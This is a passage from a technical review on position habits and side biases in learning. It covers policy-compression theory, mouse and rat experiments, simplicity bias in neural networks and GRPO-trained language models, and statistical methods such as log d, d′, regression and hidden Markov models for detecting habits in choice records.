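
where Q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a when stimulus s appears, and the logarithm is the natural one. The number β determines how strongly rewards for the current stimulus affect the choice. When β is close to zero, the learner mostly repeats the actions it takes most often overall. As β rises, the stimulus matters more and the learner's usual choice matters less.

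In a task with two equally common stimuli, let a correct choice earn 1 and an error 0, and let the learner be correct with probability c on both. It then goes left and right equally often, and its complexity is

c log₂(2c) + (1 − c) log₂[2(1 − c)].

At 75% correct, this is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.19 bits. The formula for the best policy gives c = e^β/(1 + e^β), which can be solved for β.

| Correct choices | Policy complexity, in bits | β |
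|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.20 |
| 100% | 1 | unlimited |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 100% takes 0.47 bits, almost as much as raising it from 50% to 90%. Going from 50% to 55% takes only 0.007 bits, so in a balanced task, a learner with any spare capacity should make some use of the stimulus.

Policy compression doesn't predict a preference for either side in this task. With a capacity of 0.19 bits, a learner that chooses left and right equally often can be correct on 75% of trials, whereas one that goes left on 80% of trials can reach only about 69%. If the learner has no capacity at all, every policy it can follow ignores the stimulus and is rewarded on half of trials, so the theory gives no reason to prefer always going left to tossing a coin. Policy compression can explain why a learner neglects the stimulus, but a one-sided habit needs a further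 cause, such as handedness or early luck.

Unequal base rates can supply that cause. Suppose the stimulus always shows the correct side, but that side is the left on 70% of trials. For a learner that always goes left, occasionally going right instead is worth its cost only if the average of exp(β × the gain from going right) exceeds 1. The gain is −1 on left trials and +1 on right trials, so always going left remains the best policy as long as

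0.7e^(−β) + 0.3e^β ≤ 1.

This holds for every β up to log(7/3), or about 0.85. A learner at that limit should ignore a perfectly reliable stimulus and go left every time. In a balanced task, a learner with the same β would use the stimulus enough to choose correctly on 70% of trials. The sum for the balanced task, 0.5e^(−β) + 0.5e^β, exceeds 1 for every β above zero, so the learner should always make some use of the stimulus.

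Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people online, who learned which of three keys to press for each picture. People favoured the keys they pressed most often overall, and did so more strongly when one key was the right answer to several pictures. When they had less time to respond, policy complexity fell and this bias grew. Because the researchers varied the time limit, this result is better evidence that complex policies are mentally demanding than a correlation between complexity and reward would be.

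Gershman and Lak (2025), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, reanalysed 55 sessions from an earlier experiment in which five mice turned a wheel to report which side a striped pattern was on. The pattern varied in contrast, giving nine stimuli. Correct answers on one side earned twice as much water as those on the other, and the richer side changed between blocks of trials. For each session, Gershman and Lak calculated the mouse's policy complexity and the highest average reward possible at that complexity. The mice's average reward differed from this maximum by a median of 3.1%.

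They also examined dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expects. Gershman and Lak proposed that the signal also includes a charge for complexity:

δ = r − V − log[P(a|s) / P(a)],

where r is the reward and V the expected reward. A mouse that goes left on 90% of left-stimulus trials and 50% of all trials would incur a charge of log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, for each of those correct choices. A mouse that always goes left would incur log(1/1), or zero. If dopamine teaches in this way, it strengthens a habitual choice more than an equally rewarded choice that depends on the stimulus.

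As predicted, the neurons responded less to reward when the policy cost was higher, after the researchers controlled for the amount of water and its expected value. The policy cost was correlated with the amount of water (r = 0.53), although a model without the cost term fitted clearly worse. The researchers did not manipulate the policy cost, so the analysis cannot show that it caused the weaker responses. The unequal rewards also gave the mice a reason to favour one side, and the researchers estimated each session's bias from the same choices that the model was then fitted to. The results support the form of the theory but do not explain how a bias begins in a balanced task.

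### Learning in stages

Most of these calculations describe a learner that already knows what each action earns. Liebana and colleagues recorded what mice did while they were still learning this. With its head held still, a mouse saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to bring the pattern to the centre. On some trials no pattern appeared, and the reward for either turn was random. The researchers used the full task from the first day, so any change in behaviour came from the animal's own learning.

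Thirty of the 40 mice reached 70% correct, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. At first the mice ignored the pattern's position, and in most of them the side bias grew over the early days. They could not have turned only one way for long. After an error on a high-contrast pattern, the program had a 50% chance of repeating the trial until the mouse answered correctly, so a mouse that never switched sides would eventually have stopped earning water.

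During the same early period, the mice responded faster and earned more water per minute, while their accuracy stayed at chance. This might satisfy an animal, because responding faster can earn more water than choosing more accurately. Suppose everything in a trial except the response takes 5 seconds. A mouse that takes 10 seconds to respond completes four trials a minute and, at 50% correct, earns two drops. If it cuts its response to 2 seconds, it earns 4.3 drops a minute without learning anything about the pattern. If it instead kept responding slowly but learned enough to be correct 75% of the time, it would earn only three. A trainer who watches reward per minute may therefore see steady improvement before the animal's choices follow the stimulus.

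Response times also gave the first sign that the pattern mattered, because the mice began to respond faster when a pattern was present than when the screen was blank. Their choices still did not follow the pattern's position, so chance accuracy is weak evidence that an animal has learned nothing. In other experiments, mice followed the rule on probe trials before they reliably used it to earn rewards.

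The early bias predicted what each mouse did weeks later. A mouse that had favoured the right learned mainly about patterns on the right. It turned the wheel accordingly when it saw one and made the other choice when it did not. On left-pattern trials, these one-sided mice behaved as they did when the screen was blank. Other mice learned about both sides. The two strategies reached similar accuracy because each trial with a pattern had only one, so if it was not on the right, it was on the left. The one-sided mice had to reverse their original bias to succeed this way.

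The ten mice that did not learn had completed at least 4,300 trials, well above the median number the successful mice needed. They too developed early side biases, but their choices never came to depend on the pattern.

In five other mice, Liebana and colleagues suppressed dopamine release throughout training in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps link stimuli with actions. Accuracy stayed around 50%, but the mice still developed side biases and became faster. Dopamine in this region therefore appears necessary for learning the rule but not for forming a side bias.

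#### How a network gets stuck

To explain these stages, the researchers built a small neural network that predicted the reward for each choice. Its inputs were the left pattern, the right pattern and a constant signal that represented everything unchanged between trials. The constant signal allowed the network to prefer one side regardless of which patterns appeared. The network was deep, meaning that each signal passed through two layers of adjustable connections before it affected the choice.

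Suppose the two connections on the path from a pattern to a choice have strengths u and v, so that the pattern's influence on the choice is u × v. Training changes u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u. If both are zero, neither changes. If both are 0.01, each changes only a hundredth as fast as it would if the other were 1. As each grows, the other changes faster, so a long period with little visible progress is followed by rapid improvement.

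The slow periods occur near saddle points, which are settings of the connections where the average update is zero although a better setting exists. They are named after a horse's saddle, which rises towards the front and back and falls away at the sides. A ball rolling down from the front slows near the middle before it rolls off one side. A learner near a saddle point also improves slowly, because the slope towards a better solution is very slight at first.

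A simulated mouse with an early right bias went through these steps:

1. It began with all its connections close to zero and strengthened the one from the constant signal to the right choice.
2. Because it kept choosing right, it gradually learned that right choices paid when the pattern was on the right.
3. On those trials, the constant signal and the pattern together predicted too much reward, and correcting the error weakened the constant signal's link to the right choice.
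4. It then began to choose left whenever the right pattern was absent, so its accuracy rose and its bias reversed.

Simulations that failed to learn stayed near the early saddle points, as the ten unsuccessful mice appeared to do. A network with only one layer of adjustable connections did not reproduce the initial period at 50% or the one-sided strategies. According to this account, a position habit can be a normal early stage of learning, and a learner that seems stuck in it may still be learning, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

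Only some versions of the model matched the animals. A version in which every input connected to every hidden unit could not reproduce the data, and some others produced only balanced strategies. Liebana and colleagues also acknowledge that starting with a relatively difficult task may have caused the strong biases. Their experiment therefore cannot show how many mice would go through the same stages if training began with easier patterns.

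Other neural networks also learn in stages. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a mathematical account of this for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. In their account, a solution is simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, and training moves from simple solutions to more complex ones by passing from one saddle point to the next.

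### Why networks prefer simple cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which cues a network uses when several predict the answer equally well. They trained networks on images of simple objects that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, where each of the four features identified the correct class perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that combined the features in new ways, so that each possible rule gave a different pattern of answers.

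Networks of three very different designs all relied on colour far more than on any other feature, and random starting points made little difference. One of the designs, ResNet20, also picked up some information from size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was no longer predictive, size became the dominant cue.

Scimeca and colleagues measured how simple each cue was by finding the smallest network that could learn it almost perfectly. Colour took about 1,200 adjustable parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order matches the networks' preferences. They argue that far more parameter settings follow a simple cue than follow a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a setting that follows the simple cue. By this measure, a fixed answer should be simpler than any of the four cues, because the network does not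 have to process the image.

A preference for simplicity does not mean that a network will never learn the harder rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

L + N × d,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and d is the average number of bits needed to correct the rule's predictions on each example. A simple rule has a small L. A more accurate rule has a small d, which matters more as N grows. The learner should therefore switch from a shortcut to the intended rule when

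N = (L_rule − L_shortcut) / (d_shortcut − d_rule).

To apply this to a position habit, suppose each question has two options, A and B, the intended rule is always right, and describing that rule takes, say, 10,000 more bits than stating how often A is correct.

| Questions on which A is correct | Bits lost per question by ignoring the content | Questions needed before the rule is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
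| 50% | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 12,300 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 34,900 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

The more often A is correct, the more data the learner needs before the intended rule is worth learning. If A is always correct, a learner that always picks A makes no errors, and more questions of the same kind will not help it learn the rule.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory with networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. A small watermark was harder to learn but reliable in training. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed points at which the networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. More data did not always help, because with enough examples the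 networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermark, which was not part of the intended rule.

The theory measures a rule's complexity by how quickly a network learns it, so we would expect networks to use simple rules first. Predicting how many examples they need before they switch to a more complex rule is a harder test of the theory. The experiments used supervised learning, in which the network sees the correct answer to every example, so the results may not apply exactly to learning from rewards. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn by teaching part of them. A language model that can already do arithmetic would then need fewer questions to prefer calculating the answer over always answering A.

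### How GRPO can lock in an answer

Under GRPO, a model that always answers A learns nothing from correctness, because all its answers to a question earn the same reward. The training signal weakens well before the model becomes this consistent. Suppose the program draws eight answers to each question, and the model answers A with probability p regardless of the question, with the remaining probability split equally among B, C and D. The model can learn from correctness only when the eight answers include both right and wrong ones.

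| Probability of answering A | Mixed groups when A is correct | Mixed groups when another letter is correct | Entropy of the answer, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 90% | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 57% | 24% | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Entropy measures how varied the model's answers are, and researchers call its rapid fall towards zero "entropy collapse". As the table shows, this can make a habit hard to reverse, because a model that almost never answers B is almost never rewarded for B when B is right. The original GRPO formula partly compensates by giving a rare correct answer a large advantage, but only if the model produces one. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875/0.331, or 2.65, compared with −0.38 for each of the others.

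A model that answers every question correctly gives the same answer each time it sees a particular question, so low entropy on each question doesn't prove that a model has a habit. Policy complexity can distinguish the two because it depends on how answers vary across questions. If the four letters are correct equally often, it is 2 bits for the accurate model, which uses all four equally often, and zero for a model that always answers A.

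A fixed habit can slow learning of the rule even without dividing by the standard deviation. Consider a learner with two adjustable quantities: a bias towards A, and a weight that determines how much the stimulus affects its choice between A and B. In a balanced task, if the weight is zero and the learner answers A with probability p, reward increases the weight at an average rate proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a strong habit can slow learning of the rule by a factor of about 25. On average, reward does not change the bias until the weight begins to grow, and then it starts to reduce the bias.

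When A is always correct, rewards increase the model's bias towards A, even if it answers without using the question. Once every answer in a group is A, they all earn the same reward for correctness, so that reward no longer changes the model. If the trainer also rewards brevity, the answers can still earn different amounts, and training will favour shorter responses that give A.

Language models can also repeat an action when they are choosing based on past results, without any updates to their weights. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes two failures of this kind in models that choose repeatedly among actions with uncertain rewards. A model with frequency bias repeats whichever action appears most often in its context, even if that action earns little reward. A greedy model chooses the action that has given the best reward so far and neglects actions it has not tried. Gemma2 27B,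 which Google released in 2024, did not show this frequency bias but was strongly greedy.

The paper attributes frequency bias to pretraining on text and proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy. This could work if the best action varies from task to task, so that repeating the most common action loses reward. In a confounded task, reinforcement learning would strengthen the bias, because the most common action is always right.

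The same paper describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can work out which action to take but doesn't take it. The researchers asked Gemma2 27B to write out a standard method for balancing familiar and untried actions, calculate the values the method required, and then act on them. Because of this gap, repeated choices of one option are poor evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

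### Whether a habit is useful

Treviño and colleagues argue that choice biases are adaptive and not simply failures to learn. They trained mice to swim towards the arm of a pool that displayed a particular pattern. In one version of the task, the mouse then chose between platforms on the left and right of that arm. It could rest on either one, so preferring one side had no disadvantage at this step.

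The mice had clear side preferences there, which did not change when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In 25 mice retested after 146 days, each animal's level of bias was almost the same as before. A simple computer program could identify individual mice from their side choices, and did so more accurately when it had more trials to work from.

Reward could still change the mice's choices. In another experiment with eight mice, the researchers rewarded left choices, right choices or alternation in different blocks. Their measure of one-sided runs was about 163% higher when they rewarded one side than when they rewarded alternation. People also adjusted their choices to the rewarded pattern.

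These results show that side choices can adapt to rewards and that a bias is harmless when both sides are rewarded, but they do not show that a bias helps the animal. Treviño and colleagues note that biases are common even in forced-choice tasks, where they reduce reward. They suggest that fixed patterns of action may reflect long-term regularities in nature or make skilled movements more reliable, but their experiments did not test either benefit. All the mice had also already reached at least 90% correct on an easy version of the visual task, so they had side preferences even though they knew the rule. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a habit helps an animal that has not yet learned the rule.

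A habit could help by saving time. Suppose again that everything except the response takes 5 seconds. A mouse with a side habit that responds in 1 second earns 5 rewards a minute at 50% correct. A mouse that looks at the stimulus and is correct 90% of the time earns as much even if it takes 5.8 seconds to respond, so the habit is better only if looking takes longer than that. In the experiment by Liebana and colleagues, response times kept falling as accuracy rose, so using the pattern did not make the trained mice slow. Any time saving came earlier, during the weeks when responding faster raised their reward rate and they had not yet learned what the pattern meant.

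## Detecting a habit in the record of choices

A trainer who knows only a learner's percentage of correct choices cannot tell a strong position habit from weak knowledge of the rule. Suppose a rat completes 100 trials, 50 with food on the left and 50 with food on the right. It chooses correctly on 46 of the left trials and 14 of the right trials, so it scores 60%. A second rat that chooses correctly on 30 trials of each kind also scores 60%, but it has no preference for either side. To tell the two apart, the trainer needs a record of the correct side and the chosen side on every trial.

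### Counting choices by side

The quickest check is the share of choices to each side. The first rat went left on 46 trials where left was correct and 36 where right was correct, 82 in all, while the second went left 50 times. For a language model, the equivalent is the option-A rate, the share of questions it answers with A. Researchers often summarize an animal's side choices as an index. *The ability of oriental magpies (Pica serica) to solve baited multiple-string problems* uses (R − L)/(R + L), which runs from −1 for an animal that always goes left to 1 for one that always goes right. The first rat scores −0.64. *An operant-based touchscreen morph discrimination task*, a study of ageing rats, uses the absolute value so that left and right preferences do not cancel out in a group average.

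The share of choices made to one side is misleading if that side is correct more often. If food had been on the left on 82 of the 100 trials, a rat that made no errors would also have gone left 82 times. Measuring accuracy separately for trials with food on the left and on the right avoids this problem. The first rat was correct on 92% of left trials and 28% of right trials, a difference of 64 percentage points.

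*Automating licking bias correction in a two-choice delayed match-to-sample task* calculates this difference over the last 20 trials, so that experimenters can follow it during a session. The estimate is noisy because the window is short. For an unbiased mouse that is correct on 70% of trials, with ten trials on each side, the standard error is about 20 percentage points. In *An Accumulation-of-Evidence Task Using Visual Pulses for Mice Navigating in Virtual Reality*, Pinto, Koay and colleagues (2018) let a mouse start the main task only if the difference in its warm-up trials was at most 10 points.

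The rat went right on 28% of right trials and only 8% of left trials. A rat that ignored the stimulus would go right about equally often on both, so this rat had probably learned something about the stimulus, even though its score on right trials was below chance.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Two measures called log d and log b make this comparison exact. Log d measures sensitivity, or how far choices follow the stimulus, and log b measures bias towards one side. *Behavioral sensitivity of Japanese children with and without ADHD* gives both as formulas built from ratios of correct to incorrect choices. For left and right trials, they are

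log d = ½ log[(left correct / left errors) × (right correct / right errors)]

log b = ½ log[(left correct / left errors) × (right errors / right correct)],

with logarithms to base 10. For the first rat,

log d = ½ log[(46/4) × (14/36)] = ½ log 4.47 = 0.33

log b = ½ log[(46/4) × (36/14)] = ½ log 29.6 = 0.74.

A log d of zero means that choices did not depend on the stimulus. A log b of zero means no preference for either side, and a positive log b here means a preference for the left. An unbiased rat with a log d of 0.33 would make 2.1 correct choices for every error, or 68% correct. By this measure, the habit lowered the first rat's accuracy by about eight percentage points. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* uses the same two measures to separate people's ability to detect causal relations from their tendency to report them.

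Neither formula works if the learner made no errors, or only errors, on one kind of trial. *Translational Assessments of Reward Responsiveness in the Marmoset* therefore adds 0.5 to all four counts. This changes the first rat's figures only slightly, to 0.31 and 0.71, but has a large effect on extreme records. A rat that always goes left has a log b of 2.00 after 100 balanced trials but only 1.32 after 20, despite identical behavior. Comparisons of strong habits should therefore use sessions of similar length. As with balanced accuracy, a trainer can calculate these measures only if each side is correct on some trials.

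Signal detection theory offers a second pair of measures. It is a standard way of analysing decisions about uncertain evidence, and Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes its main use as estimating discriminability and bias separately. Let H be the proportion of left trials on which the rat goes left, and F the proportion of right trials on which it goes left. Sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, are then

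d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the first rat, z(0.92) is 1.41 and z(0.72) is 0.58, so d′ is 0.82 and c is −0.99. The negative criterion indicates a preference for the left.

The two pairs are calculated in almost the same way. With log[p/(1 − p)] in place of z(p), log d is half the difference between the transformed H and F, and log b is half their sum. A trainer can use either pair, but a d′ from one experiment is not directly comparable with a log d from another.

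| Record of 50 left and 50 right trials | Overall correct | Choices to the left | log d | log b | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 correct on each side | 60% | 50% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 46 correct on the left, 14 on the right | 60% | 82% | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.82 | −0.99 |
| Always left (with corrections for empty counts) | 50% | 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −2.33 |

The rat with the strong habit followed the stimulus more closely than the unbiased rat with the same score.

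*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also applies d′ and c to language models' refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. A model that refuses everything has a perfect hit rate but a d′ of zero, because it refuses safe requests just as often.

A language model's answers can also be less informative than the strength of its preferences. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and measured how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other. It calculated sensitivity, d′, as √2 × z(AUC), where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text produces a stronger preference for "AI" than a randomly chosen human text. A model that gives the same answer to every text can still have a d′ above zero, whereas a log d based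 on its answers would be zero.

The same study tested whether signal detection theory suits these judgements by trying to change the bias alone. The researchers reversed the order of the two answers, and in other prompts told the models that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from AI. If the theory holds, neither change should affect sensitivity. The models' choices often depended on the order of the answers, so a criterion calculated from one order may not apply to the other.

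### How many trials it takes

A binomial test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one in the record. This probability is 0.0625 for five choices all to one side and 0.031 for six, so a record must contain at least six choices to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With longer records, the test can detect weaker preferences.

| Choices in the record | Choices to one side needed for p < 0.05 | True preference that such a record would detect about 80% of the time |
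|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 92% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% |
| 30 | 21 | 75% |
| 50 | 33 | 70% |
| 100 | 61 | 65% |
| 200 | 115 | 60% |

The first rat's 82 left choices are far beyond the threshold for 100 trials. Many published records are much shorter. *Side bias behaviour in dogs (Canis familiaris) is influenced by task complexity* gave each dog six choices in each task, so only a dog that chose the same side all six times could reach the threshold. In a task that offered a choice of foods, at least half of the dogs did so, while only about one in 32 would be expected to by chance. That is good evidence of side preferences in the group, but six choices provide little evidence about whether a dog that went left five times has a preference.

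Testing many animals also produces false positives. *Lateral bias in the domestic pig (Sus scrofa)* classed a pig as having a side preference if its z-score was beyond ±1.96. In a group of 40 pigs with no preference, about two would pass that threshold by chance. The test also assumes that each choice is independent of the last. If an animal goes left for 30 trials and then right for 15, its choices are much weaker evidence of a lasting preference than 45 independent choices with the same split would be.

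A habit can also make real knowledge harder to detect. The first rat's 60 correct choices out of 100 give a p-value of 0.057, so a trainer looking only at accuracy might conclude that it had learned nothing. But the rat went left 46 times on left trials and 36 times on right trials, and comparing those counts gives a p-value of about 0.02. The absence of a side preference doesn't show that an animal has learned. *Using an Automated Operant Conditioning Procedure to Test Colour Discrimination* describes two piranhas trained to choose between yellow and white. Neither reached the learning criterion, though only one had a clear preference for the right side and the other had no detectable preference.

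### Habits that change during a session

All of these counts ignore the order of the choices. Suppose a rat goes left on 50 trials in a row and then right on the next 50, with food equally often on each side in both halves. Over the session it goes left half the time, chooses correctly half the time, and has a log d and log b of zero, as expected of a rat that chooses at random. But when log b is calculated separately for each half, with 0.5 added to each count, it is 1.71 in the first and −1.71 in the second. Counting changes of side would also reveal the pattern, because this rat changes once and a random one would change about 50 times.

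For this purpose, the study of Japanese children calculated log d and log b over successive short blocks of ten rewards, while the researchers changed which response earned rewards more often. Group averages can also conceal individual habits, as with the goldfish in the 70:30 task. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes mice trained without any procedure to correct side biases. Some used both sides equally from the start, and others appeared to prefer one.

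#### Harlow's error factors

The psychologist Harry Harlow was already sorting errors by their probable causes in 1950. He had given monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always covered food. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reviews this work. On the first eight problems the monkeys were correct on 52% of second trials, and on the last 112 they were correct on over 90%. Harlow showed that the errors followed systematic patterns, and identified four main factors:

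- Stimulus perseveration is repeated choice of the wrong object, measured by runs of errors.
- Differential cue errors arise because food under the left-hand object on the first trial could mean "choose this object" or "go left". They appear as extra errors when the correct object first changes sides.
- Position preference is Harlow's term for a position habit.
- Response shift is a tendency to try the other object after success, measured by comparing errors after correct and incorrect trials.

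According to Medin, position preference caused only a small share of the monkeys' errors, so a trainer who looked only for a constant side preference would have missed the causes of most of them.

The measure for differential cue errors divides the errors on trials where the correct object first changes sides by those on comparable trials where it has not yet moved. A ratio of 1 means that the change of side caused no extra errors. Harlow found that the ratio approached 1 with practice. Davis, McDowell and Thorson (1953) found that the number of these errors fell but the ratio, if anything, rose. For example, if errors fall from 30 to 9 on trials where the object changes sides and from 15 to 3 on the comparison trials, the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Reports therefore need to give both the ratio and the number of errors.

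#### Regression on earlier choices and rewards

A regression can estimate several influences at once. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* predicted each choice from the stimulus, the outcome of the previous trial and a constant for the mouse's overall side preference. A version for the rat's task is

log odds of going left = constant + w₁ × stimulus + w₂ × previous choice + w₃ × previous correct side,

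where each variable is +1 for left and −1 for right, and the logarithm is natural. A positive w₂ means that the rat tends to repeat its last choice whether or not it earned food. A positive w₃ means that it tends to return to the last correct side, which is win-stay/lose-shift. With only the constant and the stimulus in the equation, the first rat's constant is 1.69 and its w₁ is 0.75. These are its log b and log d in natural logarithms.

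The extra terms distinguish a preference for the left from a tendency to repeat. A second rat might have no constant preference but the same w₁ and a w₂ of 1.69. After a left choice, it would go left on 92% of left trials and 72% of right trials, the same rates as the rat with the constant preference. The two differ only after a right choice. The record contains 18 right choices, after which the rat with the constant preference would go left about 15 times and the rat that tends to repeat would go left about three times.

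Campagner, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of Choice from Competing Mechanosensory and Choice-Memory Cues*, used a related method with five mice that located a pole with a single whisker. A mouse's previous choice predicted its next one on error trials but not on correct trials, where the bending of the whisker predicted the choice instead. Dividing the trials by outcome produces part of this contrast, because a correct choice always matches the pole's position, so any information about the position will help predict it. The influence of the previous choice on errors is harder to explain this way. Pinto and colleagues found a small opposite tendency in mice, to switch sides after a reward, which a simple count of left and right choices would not reveal.

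A positive w₂ does not prove that one choice influenced the next, because neighbouring choices will also resemble each other if an animal's side preference drifts slowly. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* uses simulated agents to illustrate how random fluctuations can produce this effect. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* suggests comparing the choices before and after a rewarded trial, since drift makes choices similar in both directions, while the reward can affect only later choices.

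#### Following one strategy at a time

In *Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution*, Maggi, Hock and colleagues (2024) estimate after every trial how likely an animal is to be using a strategy such as "go left". Their program keeps separate totals of choices that fit the strategy and choices that do not. Before adding a new trial, it multiplies both totals by 0.9, so recent choices count more. If all strategies are equally plausible at the start, the best estimate is the total of fitting choices divided by the sum of both totals.

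After a long run of left choices, the first total is close to 10 and the second is close to zero. If the rat then goes right every time, the estimate for "go left" falls below one half on the seventh of these trials. If old choices kept their full weight, a rat that had gone left 100 times would have to go right more than 100 times before the estimate fell that far.

In one maze experiment, this method showed that a rat kept going right for over 100 trials after the rule had changed from "go right" to "go to the lit arm". Maggi and colleagues also reanalysed records from 28 rats pressing levers. For the first rule each rat learned, the estimate's lasting rise above chance began an average of 30 trials before the run of ten correct choices that the original experimenters had used as evidence of learning. Part of this 30-trial lead comes from hindsight, because the new criterion requires the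 estimate to stay above chance until the end of the session.

The analyst must decide which strategies to test, and different strategies often predict the same choice. An animal that always switches after a loss can appear to be alternating with a probability of about 0.75. If no tested strategy has an estimated probability above one half in a two-choice task, the animal is probably using one that was not tested.

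### Dividing a session into strategies

A hidden Markov model can show when an animal changes strategy during a session. The strategy is a hidden state, because the experimenter sees only the choices, and the probability of each state depends on the state in the previous trial. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, gave each state its own regression equation. They analysed 37 trained mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a striped pattern, using only the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side.

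The method has six steps:

1. Choose a number of states. Give each one a regression equation with four inputs: the stimulus, a constant, the previous choice and the previous correct side.
2. Start with guesses for the regression weights and for the probabilities of moving between states.
3. Calculate the probability of each state on every trial from all the stimuli and choices in the session.
4. Re-estimate the weights and the probabilities of changing state, counting each trial towards a state in proportion to its probability.
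5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the fit stops improving.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with other numbers of states, and compare how well each version predicts choices that it was not fitted to.

The third step accumulates evidence across trials. Suppose a mouse is equally likely to be in an engaged state, in which it goes left on 10% of right trials, or a left-biased state, in which it goes left on 80% of them. If it goes left on a right trial, the probability that it is in the biased state rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If each state has a 95% chance of continuing to the next trial, the same error on that trial raises the probability to 98%. A correct left choice provides little evidence, because it is common in both states. The full calculation also uses later trials.

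Three states described the mice well. In the engaged state, choices depended heavily on the pattern, and in the other two the mouse favoured the left or the right. One mouse was correct on 80% of all trials, but its accuracy varied widely between states:

| State | Share of trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 69% | 90% |
| Biased to the left | 15% | 60% |
| Biased to the right | 16% | 58% |

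Because the two biased states were almost equally common, their effects on the overall share of left choices would nearly cancel. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from the method, which assigns trials to the engaged state when the choices follow the stimulus. Response times also differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice, which is separate evidence because the researchers did not use response times to fit the model.

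The median mouse stayed in the engaged state for 24 trials at a time, and in the left-biased and right-biased states for 13 and 12 trials. An older account treats errors on easy trials as independent lapses of attention. If a mouse lapsed at random on 20% of trials, each run of lapses would last only 1.25 trials on average. The three-state model predicted choices better than this account in every mouse, improving accuracy by an average of 2.8%. It also fitted better than a model in which the mouse's strategy drifted gradually. Mice changed state at least once in 83% of the 2,017 sessions.

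The number of states is partly a matter of judgement. Models with four or five states fitted slightly better, but Ashwood and colleagues kept three because they were easier to interpret. They used four for a second task, in which mice judged how fast a light flashed. In the extra state, the mice tended to repeat rewarded choices. Mice in this task usually began a session in a biased state and were unlikely to become engaged during the first 50 trials, so a trainer who tested only the start of each session would underestimate what they could do.

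#### When repeating a choice is correct

*Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning* (Le, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to a task in which a long run of left choices can be correct. Turning a wheel one way always earned a reward, and turning it the other way never did. The rewarded direction switched without a cue after a block of 15 to 25 trials, or later if the mouse was not yet correct on at least 75% of the last 15. A mouse that followed win-stay/lose-shift perfectly would make one error per block and be correct on 93 to 96% of trials. The 21 mice averaged only 62% after 30 days of training.

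Here a habit shows up in the mouse's choices after the rewarded direction changes. Le and colleagues described each block with a curve that captured how long the mouse took to switch, how sharply it switched, and how many errors it kept making afterwards. They also simulated mice that followed one fixed curve throughout. Performance varied more from block to block in 20 of the 21 real mice than in their simulated counterparts, which suggests that the real mice did not use a single strategy.

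The hidden Markov model then assigned each block to a mode with its own curve. Each mouse had two to six modes. Seventeen mice had modes of low, intermediate and high performance, and the other four had only low and high ones. In the low-performance modes, mice chose almost at random or did not switch. Because the model assigns a whole block to one mode, it cannot locate a habit that begins or ends partway through a block.

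The researchers also compared the curves with those of simulated learners. Some gradually adjusted the value of each side, and others inferred which side was currently correct. Modes resembling the inferring learners became more common with training but accounted for only about 22% of blocks on day 30. Similar curves do not prove that the mice were making either calculation.

### Side preferences with other causes

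An animal may show a clear and lasting preference for one side because that side requires less effort, not because it has a position habit. The mice in Pinto and colleagues' experiment ran on a ball with their heads held still, and a mouse that was not centred on the ball could steer more easily in one direction. The researchers considered an alignment tool critical for preventing side biases. A trainer who finds that several animals prefer the same side should therefore check the equipment before changing the training.

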